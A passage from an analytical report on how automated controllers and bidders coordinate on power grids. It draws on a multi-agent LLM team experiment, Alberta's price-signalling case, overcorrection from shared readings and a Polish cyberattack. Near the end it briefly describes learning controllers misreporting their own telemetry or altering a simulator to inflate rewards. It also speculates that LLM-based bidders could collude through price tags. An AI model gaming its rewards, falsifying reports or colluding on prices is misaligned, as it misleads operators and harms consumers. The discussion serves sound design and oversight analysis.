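Programs built on language models avoid this problem because they start with a shared language. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages help such programs look after a shared responsibility. One AI manager and eight AI coders built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The coders worked on separate parts but could all read the same files.

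The teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The shortfall ranged from about 1 to 59 percentage points across five of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers then tried several changes to the teams, with these average effects:

| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
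| Safety specification that the manager writes and shares | 15.2 points |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26.4 points |
| Specification and safety lead together | 31.8 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

Group chat helped two of the more capable models somewhat but was unreliable overall. The specification alone gave a small, inconsistent gain. Only chat and specification together reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent, and this combination was also the most reliable change in a second task, building a news recommender.

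Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system or fix problems they found, because each kept to its own part. The specification did not change how often they tested the finished system, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. The safety lead was responsible for checking the whole system and had the authority to change anyone's code.

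These agents shared one task, so the experiment does not show what rivals would do with a chat channel. It does suggest that a message achieves little if nobody has the job of acting on it. The lack of a joint procedure between reliability coordinators was a similar weakness in the 2003 blackout.

### What existing protocols can carry

Most infrastructure protocols were designed for readings and commands, but several can carry more:

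| Type of message | What can carry it | Usual recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | DNP3, IEC 60870-5-104, ICCP | Operator, or a neighbouring operator by agreement |
| Request to hold off | GOOSE | Devices on the same substation network |
| Schedule or operating limit | ICCP and required data submissions | Operator |
| Part of a control policy | Settings and curves at an IEEE 1547 port | Utility or aggregator |
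| Answer to a request | IEEE 2030.5, in which a device can report that it is opting out of a scheduled event | Utility or aggregator |
| Promise or explanation | Free text over ICCP, or a phone call | Control-room staff |

The main gap is in the last row. Staff can type a promise or an explanation, but no common format lets a controller interpret one, compare it with later readings and record whether the sender did what it said. A promise to hold output below 5 MW until noon would need little more than a limit, an end time and the sender's identity. Existing formats can express all three as an instruction from a utility, so the obstacle is mostly a lack of agreement on a common format for promises.

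The other gap is between the two batteries, which are rivals. They could exchange readings or promises over ordinary internet connections, but no standard requires it, and their owners may have legal reasons to avoid it. Antitrust laws in many countries restrict communication among competing firms, as Awaya and Krishna note. A promise to hold back output protects the line if it is near its voltage limit and otherwise raises prices. Rivals may also be able to signal without a dedicated channel, for example through the digits of a published bid.

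## Can published market data help automated bidders coordinate?

In August 2013, the body that polices Alberta's electricity market alleged that large power companies were signalling to one another through patterns in their published offers. The case is unusually well documented because a regulator held a hearing on it and economists later obtained the offers. The companies used human traders, but software could have read their data feed just as easily.

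### The auction and the hourly list

*Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) describes Alberta's market rules at the time, under which each hour had a separate auction. Owners offered up to seven blocks of electricity from each generating unit, each block with a quantity and a minimum price between $0 and $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The Alberta Electric System Operator accepted blocks from the cheapest upwards until supply met demand. The last block accepted set the price at that moment, and every seller received the average of these prices over the hour.

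Owners had to offer all their available capacity. Alberta let a company decide on its own to charge far above cost, because the profits help pay for new power stations, but did not let it coordinate with rivals. Five companies controlled roughly two-thirds of the province's capacity.

Owners had to submit their first offers by noon the day before and could change their prices until two hours before the hour began. From July 2000, the operator also published the Historical Trading Report about ten minutes after each hour ended. It listed the price and quantity of every block, both as first submitted and as finally offered, but not the owners' names. A version with names followed after 60 days.

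Offers for the hour from 5 to 6 a.m. appeared at about 6:10. By then it was too late to change prices for the hours starting at 6, 7 and 8, so rivals could first respond in the hour starting at 9, four hours after the start of the hour the offers covered. The list was therefore an almost noiseless public signal, and it omitted only who had made each offer.

### A signature in the cents

Here is an invented example of how a company could make itself recognisable. Suppose it makes a fifth of all high-priced offers and ends 90% of them in 37 cents, an ending that other companies use 1% of the time. One hour's anonymous list includes offers at $912.00, $925.37, $940.50 and $951.37. The probability that a block ending in .37 belongs to this company is

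$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96.$$

Rivals can learn the habit from the offers published with bidders' names after 60 days. The habit costs the company almost nothing, because a few cents rarely change the order in which the operator accepts blocks.

TransCanada, one of the five large companies, used a more elaborate pattern in its prices. On the first day of a month, they ended in .06, .15, .24 and so on, in steps of nine cents. These endings rose by one cent a day until the fourth, then by ten cents a day until the seventh, and the cycle restarted on the eighth. Brown and colleagues found that 86.5% of TransCanada's offers above $100 fitted this pattern between January 2011 and June 2013. A large rival that attributed every matching block to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time.

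Capital Power used a different pattern in only about 10% of hours, offering at least four blocks at prices exactly one dollar apart. One afternoon in February 2013, for example, it moved several blocks of coal power from below $30 to a series running from $936 to $942. ATCO, another large company, could have recognised such a series with 80% accuracy, but the other large companies would have been right only about a third of the time. ATCO's own offers often fell within a dollar of the series and looked like part of it, and only ATCO could tell which offers were its own.

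Companies could also be recognisable without trying to be, because the size of a block often just reflects the capacity of the unit behind it. Among offers above $100, every block of 230 or 270 MW came from TransAlta.

### The allegations and the order

CRA (2011), a consultancy working for Alberta's market monitor, had already warned that data on rivals' prices and quantities could help companies signal price increases and check whether others followed. In May 2013 the monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator, issued a draft recommendation on changing the list, as its *Options for Revision of the Historical Trading Report* (2013) announced.

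In its August report, the monitor described ten days between August 2011 and April 2013 on which it believed companies had used the list to coordinate. In the monitor's account, one company would move some of its capacity to very high prices and "tag" the offers with a recognisable pattern to show that it meant to keep them there for the following hours. Rivals could then raise their own offers to just below that level without fear that the first company would undercut them.

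PYMNTS, a business news site, reported the monitor's claim that the list had several times raised prices by hundreds of dollars. According to the article's headline, the system operator called the price fixing "miniscule".

The companies opposed the monitor's proposed changes, and in December 2015 the monitor took the matter to the Alberta Utilities Commission. Brown and colleagues note that the monitor's written evidence for the hearing no longer mentioned tagging, and that most of the argument was about what each company could do alone. In May 2017, a majority of the commission found that the list had strengthened companies' market power in certain conditions. It also found that companies could use the list for signalling, but that the evidence did not show coordination "in any specific instance". It ordered the operator to stop publishing the list, which the operator did within a week.

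### Did companies respond to the list?

The monitor gave Brown and colleagues a version of the lists with names attached. They picked out daytime hours from November 2011 to June 2013 in which a company's rivals had unexpectedly moved more than 100 MW above or below $100. They estimated how much more likely the company was to make a similar change, of at least 10 MW, one to six hours later. If the company was reading the list, its responses should begin four hours after its rivals' change.

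Two of the three companies studied showed a clear response at four hours. The chance of a change rose by 2.5 percentage points for ATCO, which made one in 12% of hours on average, and by 2.2 points for Capital Power, which made one in 6%. TransCanada showed no such response. It seemed to react after three hours, which is too soon to be a response to the list but fits a response to other public data, such as the market price and each plant's output.

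It is less certain that companies recognised one another. Capital Power responded to changes by ATCO and TransCanada after four hours and showed no significant response to other companies, but a formal test could not rule out that it treated all of them alike. Prices provide somewhat better evidence. When TransCanada raised its offers, its new prices followed Capital Power's earlier ones, even after accounting for the prices of all rivals together. When Capital Power's one-dollar series had appeared four hours earlier, TransCanada's new prices were about $30 lower on average. TransCanada may have been accepting an invitation to price just below the series, but it would have done the same if it simply wanted to undercut a rival.

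The data also showed only that an offer had changed since noon the day before, not exactly when, so some of the apparent responses could have happened before the relevant list came out.

### Profits that the companies passed up

High prices alone do not show that companies coordinated. Suppose a company has 1,000 MW of capacity that costs $20 per MWh to run. If it offers all of it at a low price, the market price is $50 and it earns $30,000 in an hour. If it offers 200 MW at a price too high to sell and the market price rises to $300, it earns $224,000 on the remaining 800 MW. The company can do this without coordinating with anyone, and Alberta's rules allowed it.

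Now suppose rivals respond by raising their offers for several hundred megawatts to $900, and demand is high enough for the operator to need some of that power. The first company could offer its idle 200 MW at $890, displace some of its rivals' blocks and earn about $176,000 more that hour. If it leaves the 200 MW unsold, it must have a reason other than that hour's profit. It may be holding back because it expects its rivals to stop cooperating if it takes the sale, which is the kind of restraint that repeated-game theory describes.

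Brown and Eckert (2019), in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, looked for such missed gains in 2013. On 8 March, for example, Capital Power kept 467 MW at $974 to $980 all day. By early evening TransCanada had moved 320 MW of coal power to between $835 and $950, just below it. The price that day peaked at $850, so Capital Power's blocks stayed idle while its rivals earned many times the cost of running them. (Capital Power also earned the high price on everything else it sold.)

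For each hour from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m., they estimated each company's expected profit from its actual offers, using 1,000 random draws to represent uncertain demand and wind. They then recalculated the profit with the company's high-priced offers moved up or down in steps of $100, keeping rivals' offers unchanged. For Capital Power, they also tested 13 alternatives in which the company lowered the offer prices for its gas plants.

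Capital Power could often have earned more, usually by lowering its high offers. With similar amounts of spare capacity in the market, it passed up about $5,800 an hour more on days when it used its one-dollar series (tagged days) than on other days. Its average profit was roughly $120,000 an hour. In the quarter of hours with the least spare capacity, it passed up about $13,900 an hour on tagged days and $8,100 on other days. TransCanada passed up about $17,500 and $15,700 in the same hours, a difference small enough to be due to chance. ATCO's offers were consistent with a company maximising its own profit.

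Brown and Eckert conclude that tagging may have helped companies coordinate on high prices. They checked that power station start-up costs could not explain the missed gains. But their calculation uses rivals' actual offers for the hour, which each company had to guess from a list four hours old. It also chooses the best of many alternatives for each hour, so it will find some missed gains for any company that makes ordinary mistakes. The gap between Capital Power's tagged and untagged days is therefore better evidence than the gains, though it could have another cause if the company tagged its offers on days when rivals were harder to predict.

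### A better forecast

The other explanation is that the list helped each company independently work out the best price to charge. Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas (2021), in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, estimated how much the list raised prices, whatever the companies' motives. They used confidential records that timed every offer change to the minute from 2010 to 2015, a total of 52,584 hours. For each hour, they undid the price changes companies had made after the last useful list came out and recalculated the market price. They also allowed for how large consumers and importers would have reacted to the different price.

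One of their examples is the hour from 9 to 10 a.m. on 6 September 2011. The list published soon after 6 a.m. showed no offers between $620 and $955.65. In the next 50 minutes, companies moved 542 MW into a band from $920.56 to $955.01, which is 64 cents below the top of the gap. Their records show that about 400 MW of this had been offered at less than $60 and the rest at $986 or more. The hour's price was $848.80, but it would have been $295.43 without the late changes.

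Over the six years, the late changes raised the average price from $56.58 to $59.06, a difference equal to 4.2% of the observed price. They raised the price in 14% of hours, lowered it in 23% and left it unchanged in the rest, so the average increase came from a fairly small number of expensive hours. The effect was close to zero when plenty of capacity was idle. It grew as spare capacity shrank, then faded when almost none was left and prices would have been high anyway. The changes added about $1.14 billion to the value of the electricity that Albertans consumed, although the average increase seems modest beside the monitor's examples.

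This estimate assumes that the list caused the late changes, but a company might also have changed its prices because a power station had failed or the wind had dropped. On the other hand, the method leaves out any effect of earlier lists. Brown and colleagues also object to calculations of this kind because companies would have submitted different initial offers if they had known they could not revise them in response to new information. Olmstead and Ayres worked for the monitor that brought the case, although their study was peer-reviewed.

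Olmstead and colleagues interpret the result as companies learning about their rivals and then acting alone. That fits the September example well. A company that sees nothing on offer between $620 and $955 has good reason to price just below $955, and it doesn't need to know who owns the block above.

Better forecasting explains Capital Power's behaviour in 2013 less well, because a company that only forecasts better should make more of the profitable sales available to it, not pass up more of them. The tags are harder to interpret. Industry participants told Brown and Eckert that traders may use patterns to find their own offers in public data. An employee might also create a pattern out of boredom. TransCanada's pattern ended around the time of the monitor's August 2013 report, but a company might well drop even an innocent habit after a regulator called it suspicious.

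Tags could also help companies settle on one of several stable arrangements in which each is already doing the best it can. The companies would then be communicating without passing up any profits. The evidence that promptly published data raised prices is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that companies coordinated. The commission reached roughly the same conclusion.

### If the traders had been programs

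Software could carry out every step in the monitor's account. It could read each list within a second, compare it with thousands of possible patterns and submit new prices well before the deadline. The named offers released after 60 days would make good training data, because they show which bidder submitted each anonymous block.

However, a program that learns by trial and error would probably struggle to invent a tag. Changing the last two digits of a price brings no reward until rivals respond to it, and rivals have no reason to respond until the digits mean something. But the program could easily acquire a tag by accident. If a programmer's rounding rule makes every price end in .50 or .25, rivals can recognise the program by those endings. A bidder built on a language model might not need to invent a tag, since its training data could include published accounts of the Alberta case.

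Hiding the list might also affect programs less. In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, hiding the rival's output lowered the learning sellers' profits only slightly. But each of those sellers chose a single quantity and could not tag anything. A closer test would put learning programs and language models into an auction with Alberta's rules and vary whether the offers are published after ten minutes, after 60 days or never, and with or without names.

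### Cooperation at someone else's expense

In Clean Up, everyone who eats apples is also a player, so the group's total reward is a reasonable measure of whether cooperation helped. Electricity consumers in Alberta were not bidders, so the sellers' combined profit leaves out the effect on them. The hour of 6 September 2011 would have looked like a success by that measure.

When two batteries hold back output, their readings look the same whether the batteries are protecting a line near its voltage limit or just raising the price. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a grid operator with the same information would have ordered them to hold back.

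Monitoring and retaliation sustain restraint in the same way whether batteries are protecting a line or keeping prices up, so better observation can strengthen either kind of cooperation. It helps that the two depend on somewhat different data. Batteries mostly need a line's voltage and loading to protect it, but they need to know what rivals are offering and how much they are selling to keep prices up. CRA singled out data that let companies infer rivals' offers, and found that other published data in Alberta did not materially increase the risk of coordination.

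### What to publish, when and to whom

Publishing market data has benefits. Companies and other groups that Alberta's monitor consulted said that open data helped consumers adjust their use to prices, encouraged smaller companies to take part and reduced the risk premiums that traders charge. Brown and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Holmberg and Wolak, in which sellers that compete only once compete harder and charge smaller markups when they know more about one another's costs. In a market that repeats every hour, the same openness can make collusion easier.

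Governments have made different choices about disclosure. In 2013 the European Union required electricity companies to disclose outages and the output of individual plants. In the United States, FERC considered requiring more disclosure in natural gas markets, but dropped the idea in 2015 after the Department of Justice warned that it could help companies coordinate.

| Option | What it would have taken away from Alberta's bidders | What they would have kept |
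|---|---|---|
| Longer delay | The chance to answer a rival's offer on the same day | Knowledge of lasting habits, and a slow way to check on rivals |
| Totals for price bands | Price endings and block sizes, and so most tags | A rough picture of where rivals' offers are and where the gaps lie |
| No names | Very little, since patterns revealed many owners | Every price and quantity |
| Disclosure to the regulator only | All direct data on rivals' offers | The market price and each plant's output |

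Delaying publication by a day would have prevented what happened on 8 March 2013, when TransCanada moved its offers below Capital Power's within hours. Australia publishes named offers after one day and New Zealand after two weeks, according to Brown and Eckert. Delay is weaker protection against a lasting arrangement, because companies that expect to compete for years can wait two weeks to find out who broke it. Olmstead and colleagues believe that the data Alberta releases after 60 days are too old to affect offers much, but say that this still needs research.

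The monitor originally wanted to replace the list with totals for price bands. That would have removed the cents that identified TransCanada's offers, but it would have done less to stop companies from using the list to improve their forecasts. With bands $100 wide, the list of 6 September 2011 would still have shown nothing on offer between $700 and $900, and at least 245 MW between $900 and $1,000. Companies would have known about the gap but not that it ended at $955.65, so they would have had to guess how high they could safely price their offers. Coarser data also carries a theoretical risk, because hiding details can help cartels that divide up a market by making cheating less tempting.

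Giving offers only to the regulator keeps them from rivals entirely, but it also keeps them from consumers and independent researchers. Brown and Eckert's study of missed profits, for example, relied mainly on publicly released named offers. After 2017, Alberta combined the two approaches by giving the regulator full records with times and releasing named offers to the public after 60 days. Companies may still have been able to estimate rivals' offers, though less precisely, from real-time data on prices and plant output, as CRA had warned in 2011.

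Alberta still had high prices after the list ended. *Simplified versus integrated market designs*, a review of the province's market, reports that companies' use of market power rose from 2021, as ownership became more concentrated. In 2024 the province introduced a rule that limits the offers of large companies' gas plants once generators have earned enough to support investment. The operator's final reform proposal of August 2025 keeps a version of this rule but initially raises the ceiling on offers from $999.99 to $1,500 per MWh. A limit on offers restrains companies whether they raise prices alone or together, so a regulator can apply it without proving what the digits in their offers meant.

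## When does sharing measurements make matters worse?

Alberta's published offers probably hurt consumers because they were useful to sellers. Shared measurements can also cause trouble among controllers that are all designed to fix the same problem, if each responds as though it were the only one responding.

### Too many helpers

Suppose a grid is 100 MW short of power. Each of $n$ controllers reads the shortage and corrects a fraction $k$ of it, so the error at the next step is

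$$e_{t+1} = (1 - nk)\,e_t.$$

With $k = 0.3$, three controllers reduce the shortage to 10 MW in one step. Five controllers add 150 MW, which turns the shortage into a 50 MW surplus. The next step produces a 25 MW shortage, and the swings keep shrinking until the error dies out. Seven controllers add 210 MW, which produces a 110 MW surplus. The next step produces a 121 MW shortage, and the swings keep growing until equipment trips or the controllers reach their limits. The error dies out only if $nk$ is below 2.

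Every reading in this example is exact, so better meters wouldn't help, but removing some of the readings would. If only three of the seven controllers received the error reading, they would nearly eliminate the error. Giving the same reading to the other four makes the system unstable.

Delay makes this worse. If readings are one step old, the error follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - nk\,e_{t-1},$$

and settles only if $nk$ is below 1. Four controllers do nothing in the first step after a 100 MW shortage appears, because their readings still show no error. They then add 120 MW, and in the next step another 120 MW, because their readings still show the original shortage. The grid now has a surplus of 140 MW, and later swings are larger. For readings $d$ steps old, the limit on $nk$ is $2\sin\left(\pi/(4d+2)\right)$.

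| Age of readings, in steps | Limit on $nk$ | Most controllers that can settle with $k = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.28 | None |

Delaying records can help rivals cooperate in repeated games, but the delay doesn't help a controller that uses the data to balance supply and demand.

Assigning each controller a share of the correction solves the problem. If seven controllers divide the 0.3 among themselves, together they correct 30% of the error per step and settle even when readings are four steps old. With prompt readings, they could divide up the whole error and fix it in one step, but with readings one step old, the system would swing forever between a shortage and a surplus of 100 MW. To assign shares, someone has to know how many controllers are responding, which a measurement of the error doesn't reveal. The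 HPCC senders in Alibaba's data centres mostly don't need to know this, because equal percentage cuts add up to roughly the right total however many senders there are.

Neither problem appears in standard gridworlds. If every agent in Clean Up sees a dirty river and rushes to clean it, they waste time and leave apples unpicked, but the river can't become too clean, whereas too much correction on a power grid creates a new emergency. Gridworld agents also get their observations without delay, so a designer could test six controllers with $k = 0.3$ in a simulator and find that they settle every time, only for them to diverge on real readings that are one step old.

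### The 50.2 Hz problem

Until 2011, German rules required solar inverters on low-voltage networks to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 Hz to 50.2 Hz. According to ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), small plants often use frequency limits to detect that their part of the network has lost its connection to the main grid. They then shut down to avoid keeping local lines live and endangering people. Disconnecting is sensible for a single inverter, but frequency is nearly the same throughout continental Europe, so all the inverters would have disconnected almost at once.

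According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), about 9 GW of solar could have disconnected on a sunny day, while the European grid's balancing reserve could cover up to 3 GW. If a surplus of 1 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, the inverters would have turned it into a shortage of 8 GW by disconnecting together. Less accurate frequency meters would have been safer, because some inverters would have disconnected early and others late.

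*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the German standards body FNN, recommended two remedies that required no additional measurement. Inverters could reduce their output gradually as frequency rose, or different types could disconnect at different frequencies. Either way, the total reduction in output would depend on how far frequency had risen. FNN counted about 315,000 existing units that needed new settings, at a total cost of €65 million to €175 million. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems well above 100 kW.

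The German government made retrofits mandatory in 2012. The work ran late because it involved network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). An engineer quoted in pv Europe's *Fact check* says that solar systems in Germany have reduced their output gradually since 2012 instead of switching off.

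Other countries had similar settings. ENTSO-E calculated that no more than about 6,000 MW of installed capacity across continental Europe should disconnect at 50.2 Hz, but expected about 8,200 MW to keep that setting after the German and Italian retrofits. Germany also found that plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect if frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already be short of power.

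Regulators found these dangers through studies rather than a blackout, so exactly how the grid would have responded is uncertain. Large synchronized losses do happen, as when data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid together.

### When everyone can see the imbalance

Published data has already caused swings in the Netherlands. In much of Europe, companies that supply or use electricity must keep to a schedule and pay for deviations, but they can earn money if a deviation reduces the grid's overall imbalance. The Dutch and Belgian grid operators encourage these helpful deviations by publishing near-real-time data. The Dutch data, on TenneT's *Balance delta* page, updates once a minute with a delay of a few minutes. Doucet (2023) reports that this practice reduced the reserve power both countries had to use.

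In November 2024, however, TenneT reported persistent swings of up to 1 GW in its use of reserves, because companies were responding so strongly and quickly to the data. It considered these swings a risk to the stability of the continental grid. TenneT responded by increasing the data's delay from two minutes to five, arranging more reserves, redesigning its own controller and limiting how fast plants and batteries could change their output (Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*). Older data makes swings worse in the simple example above, but the longer delay could still help if it made responding less profitable, so that fewer batteries took part. Lips and Lens were not certain that the measures would work.

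The problem has also been modelled as a game. A power station fails and leaves the grid 200 MW short, and two companies can each supply 150 MW. A company that responds alone helps the grid and earns money, but if both respond, they create a 100 MW surplus and both lose money. In one stable outcome, one company always responds and the other stays out. In another, each decides at random whether to respond. In one version of the game, each responds 71% of the time, so both respond in about half of all cases. The companies could avoid this by taking turns, but they would have to communicate beforehand.

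Learning from experience did not reliably solve the problem. With some learning settings, both companies still responded more than half the time. A company that makes money overall has little reason to change its strategy just because it sometimes overreacts.

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation based on 2023 Belgian data. Batteries discharged at full power when the published price rose above one threshold and charged at full power when it fell below another. With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. With 450 MW or more, costs were higher than with no batteries, but the batteries were still profitable.

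Belgium calculates imbalance payments from 15-minute averages, which hid the harm. When batteries overshot in one direction and then the other, much of the error cancelled out. As capacity grew, the minute-by-minute imbalances changed clearly while the averages stayed nearly the same. A penalty based on the averages would therefore have missed most of the overreaction, even with perfect meters.

The batteries in Bruninx and colleagues' study did not account for their own effect on the price, and more sophisticated controllers would probably do better. But the Dutch swings happened with real companies that had money at stake and could adapt.

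### Prices and routes

A price can also act as a shared measurement. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses what happens when customers see wholesale electricity prices and adjust their use. In the simplest version of its model, the grid operator expects the next period's demand to equal the last period's, and sets the price at which producers would supply that much.

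Suppose a 1% price rise cuts demand by 0.5% and increases supply by 0.4%. If the price starts 10% too high, customers use about 5% less. The operator plans for that lower demand and sets a price about 12.5% too low. Customers then use too much, and the next price is about 15.6% too high. If demand fell by only 0.3% for each 1% rise in price, each swing would be a quarter smaller than the one before.

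Under real-time pricing, the market settles if the ratio of customers' price responsiveness to generators' stays below one at every price, and can become unstable if the ratio goes higher. In one simulated day, real-time pricing made the market 51 times as volatile as it was when customers ignored prices. Forecasting from a longer history of demand helped only a little. In the simulations, such forecasts could not make the market settle from every starting point once the ratio passed about 1.05. The risk was much lower when only a small share of demand responded to prices.

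Electric cars could produce a similar surge if many chargers start when a cheap tariff begins. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, warns that synchronized charging could change demand by 1.7 to 3.6 GW in a single step. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to be able to wait a random time of up to 1,800 seconds. If chargers totalling 1.8 GW all used the full range, demand would rise by about 60 MW a minute for half an hour. NESO considers the random delay helpful, but notes that demand that follows prices could still quickly change by several gigawatts.

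Extra information can also do lasting harm without causing any swings. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) give an example in which drivers who learn of another road all end up with longer journeys. In the version below, their abstract units stand for thousands of cars and tens of minutes. Drivers can take a direct road or a two-part route, which uses road A or B for the first half and road C or D for the second. Everyone knows the direct road, but on the two-part route 3,250 drivers know only A and C, and the other 1,000 know only B and D. Then a navigation app shows the larger group road B.

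| Route | Cars before | Cars after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| A, then C | 750 | 0 |
| B, then C | 0 | 1,500 |
| B, then D | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Journey time for every driver** | **25 minutes** | **27.5 minutes** |

The larger group switches from road A to road B, which becomes crowded. The smaller group moves to the direct road and slows it down too. No driver can save time by being the only one to switch. Even a perfect live traffic map wouldn't help, but a planner could restore the 25-minute journeys by assigning routes.

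Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in one restricted class of road networks, which includes few real ones, extra information about roads never hurts the drivers who receive it. In any other network, it hurts them for some combination of traffic and travel times. The proof doesn't show how often this happens on real roads.

Agents with the same goal may not do better if they all see more, because an additional response may not help after others have responded. These cases weaken the opposite conclusion, which gridworlds might suggest. In Lips and Lens's game, the second company does harm by doing what would have helped if it were alone.

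### When the readings stop

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The companies that run the local distribution networks lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national cybersecurity response team. The farms kept generating, and the national grid remained stable. The attackers' access might have let them disrupt generation too, but CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the grid at the time.

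The operators lost monitoring and control together because both depended on the same equipment. A gridworld agent also loses both when another agent leaves its window, but it knows why it can't see the other agent. An operator whose screen stops updating may not know whether a plant has failed, lost its communication link or been attacked.

The same attackers struck a smaller power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant's steam turbine stopped briefly, without interrupting heat or electricity for customers. Maintenance was under way, so the plant's owner first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The attackers had reached the plant through a private mobile network that a distribution operator used for telemetry. CERT Polska recommends isolating devices on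 such networks from one another, so that a connection meant for reporting to the operator doesn't also link the sites.

A controller that treated missing reports as defection would have penalized the Polish farms while they were still generating. Communication failures are another source of false alarms, which can make cooperation impossible in repeated games. But if missing reports never have consequences, a plant owner who wants to break a commitment has a reason to stop reporting first. An on-site recorder can help with both problems if it keeps storing readings when the link fails and the grid operator can collect them later. The operator can then postpone any penalty until it has the record. To run the grid in the meantime, it would still need a second communication link or readings from nearby equipment.

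### When the readings are false

False readings are harder to deal with because an operator may not know that anything is wrong. A state estimator can often catch a single faulty meter, but it checks only whether the readings are consistent. Someone who falsifies several readings in a coordinated way can make them fit a network that is physically possible but different from the real one.

Sharing can make a single false reading more harmful. Suppose three controllers with $k = 0.3$ all use one sensor that overstates a shortage by 30 MW. They settle on a real surplus of 30 MW, where the sensor reads zero. If each controller had its own sensor and only one was wrong, the surplus would be 10 MW. If the controllers shared all three readings and used the middle one, the false reading would have no effect. Sharing several independent measurements is therefore safer than distributing one widely.

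Equipment owners, like attackers, can have a reason to falsify data. Suppose a battery's owner earns €100 an hour for keeping 5 MWh in reserve, but the battery holds only 3 MWh. An honest report would forfeit the payment. If the operator calls on the reserve in 2% of hours, lying is profitable unless the penalty for failing to deliver is more than €5,000. Surprise tests in another 10% of hours would reduce the necessary penalty to about €830.

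A learning controller can misreport without understanding deception. If it writes its own status report and its reward depends on the contents, trial and error can lead it to report whatever values earn the highest reward. Gallego's cheating programs had to alter a simulator to inflate their rewards, but a controller that can edit its own telemetry has an easier way to do so. Designers can reduce this risk by calculating rewards from a meter that the controller can't alter.

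Three kinds of protection cover different parts of the problem:

- **Independent metering** means that someone other than the owner controls the instrument. A meter at the grid connection can show directly whether a battery delivered 5 MW. It can also limit false claims about stored energy. If a 10 MWh battery has sent out a net 7 MWh since it was last full, it has at most 3 MWh left. The meter can't reveal the owner's reasons or how the battery will respond to a fault.
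- **Signed data** carries a code that lets the receiver check which device sent a reading and whether anyone has changed it since. This protects readings on their way to the control centre. It doesn't help if the sensor is wrong or the owner falsifies the value before the device signs it.
- **Cross-checks** compare a report with other evidence, such as a neighbour's meter, the flow on a nearby line or a surprise test. They work best when one party doesn't control all the sources, as in the earlier example of two grid operators with a meter at each end of a shared line. They are weakest where many small plants share one meter, since a plant can blame a discrepancy on its neighbours.

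Gridworld agents rarely have to decide whether to believe their observations. An agent that learned from true observations to retaliate against defection would probably treat a forged reading as a real defection. By forging one, an outsider could start a conflict between two controllers that had both kept their commitments. Gridworld records of good behaviour are also unusually trustworthy. In the Clean Up experiment with human players, the game filled in the contribution bars. If players had reported their own cleaning, a free-rider could have displayed a full bar without cleaning the river, and the bars would probably have done much less to sustain cooperation.
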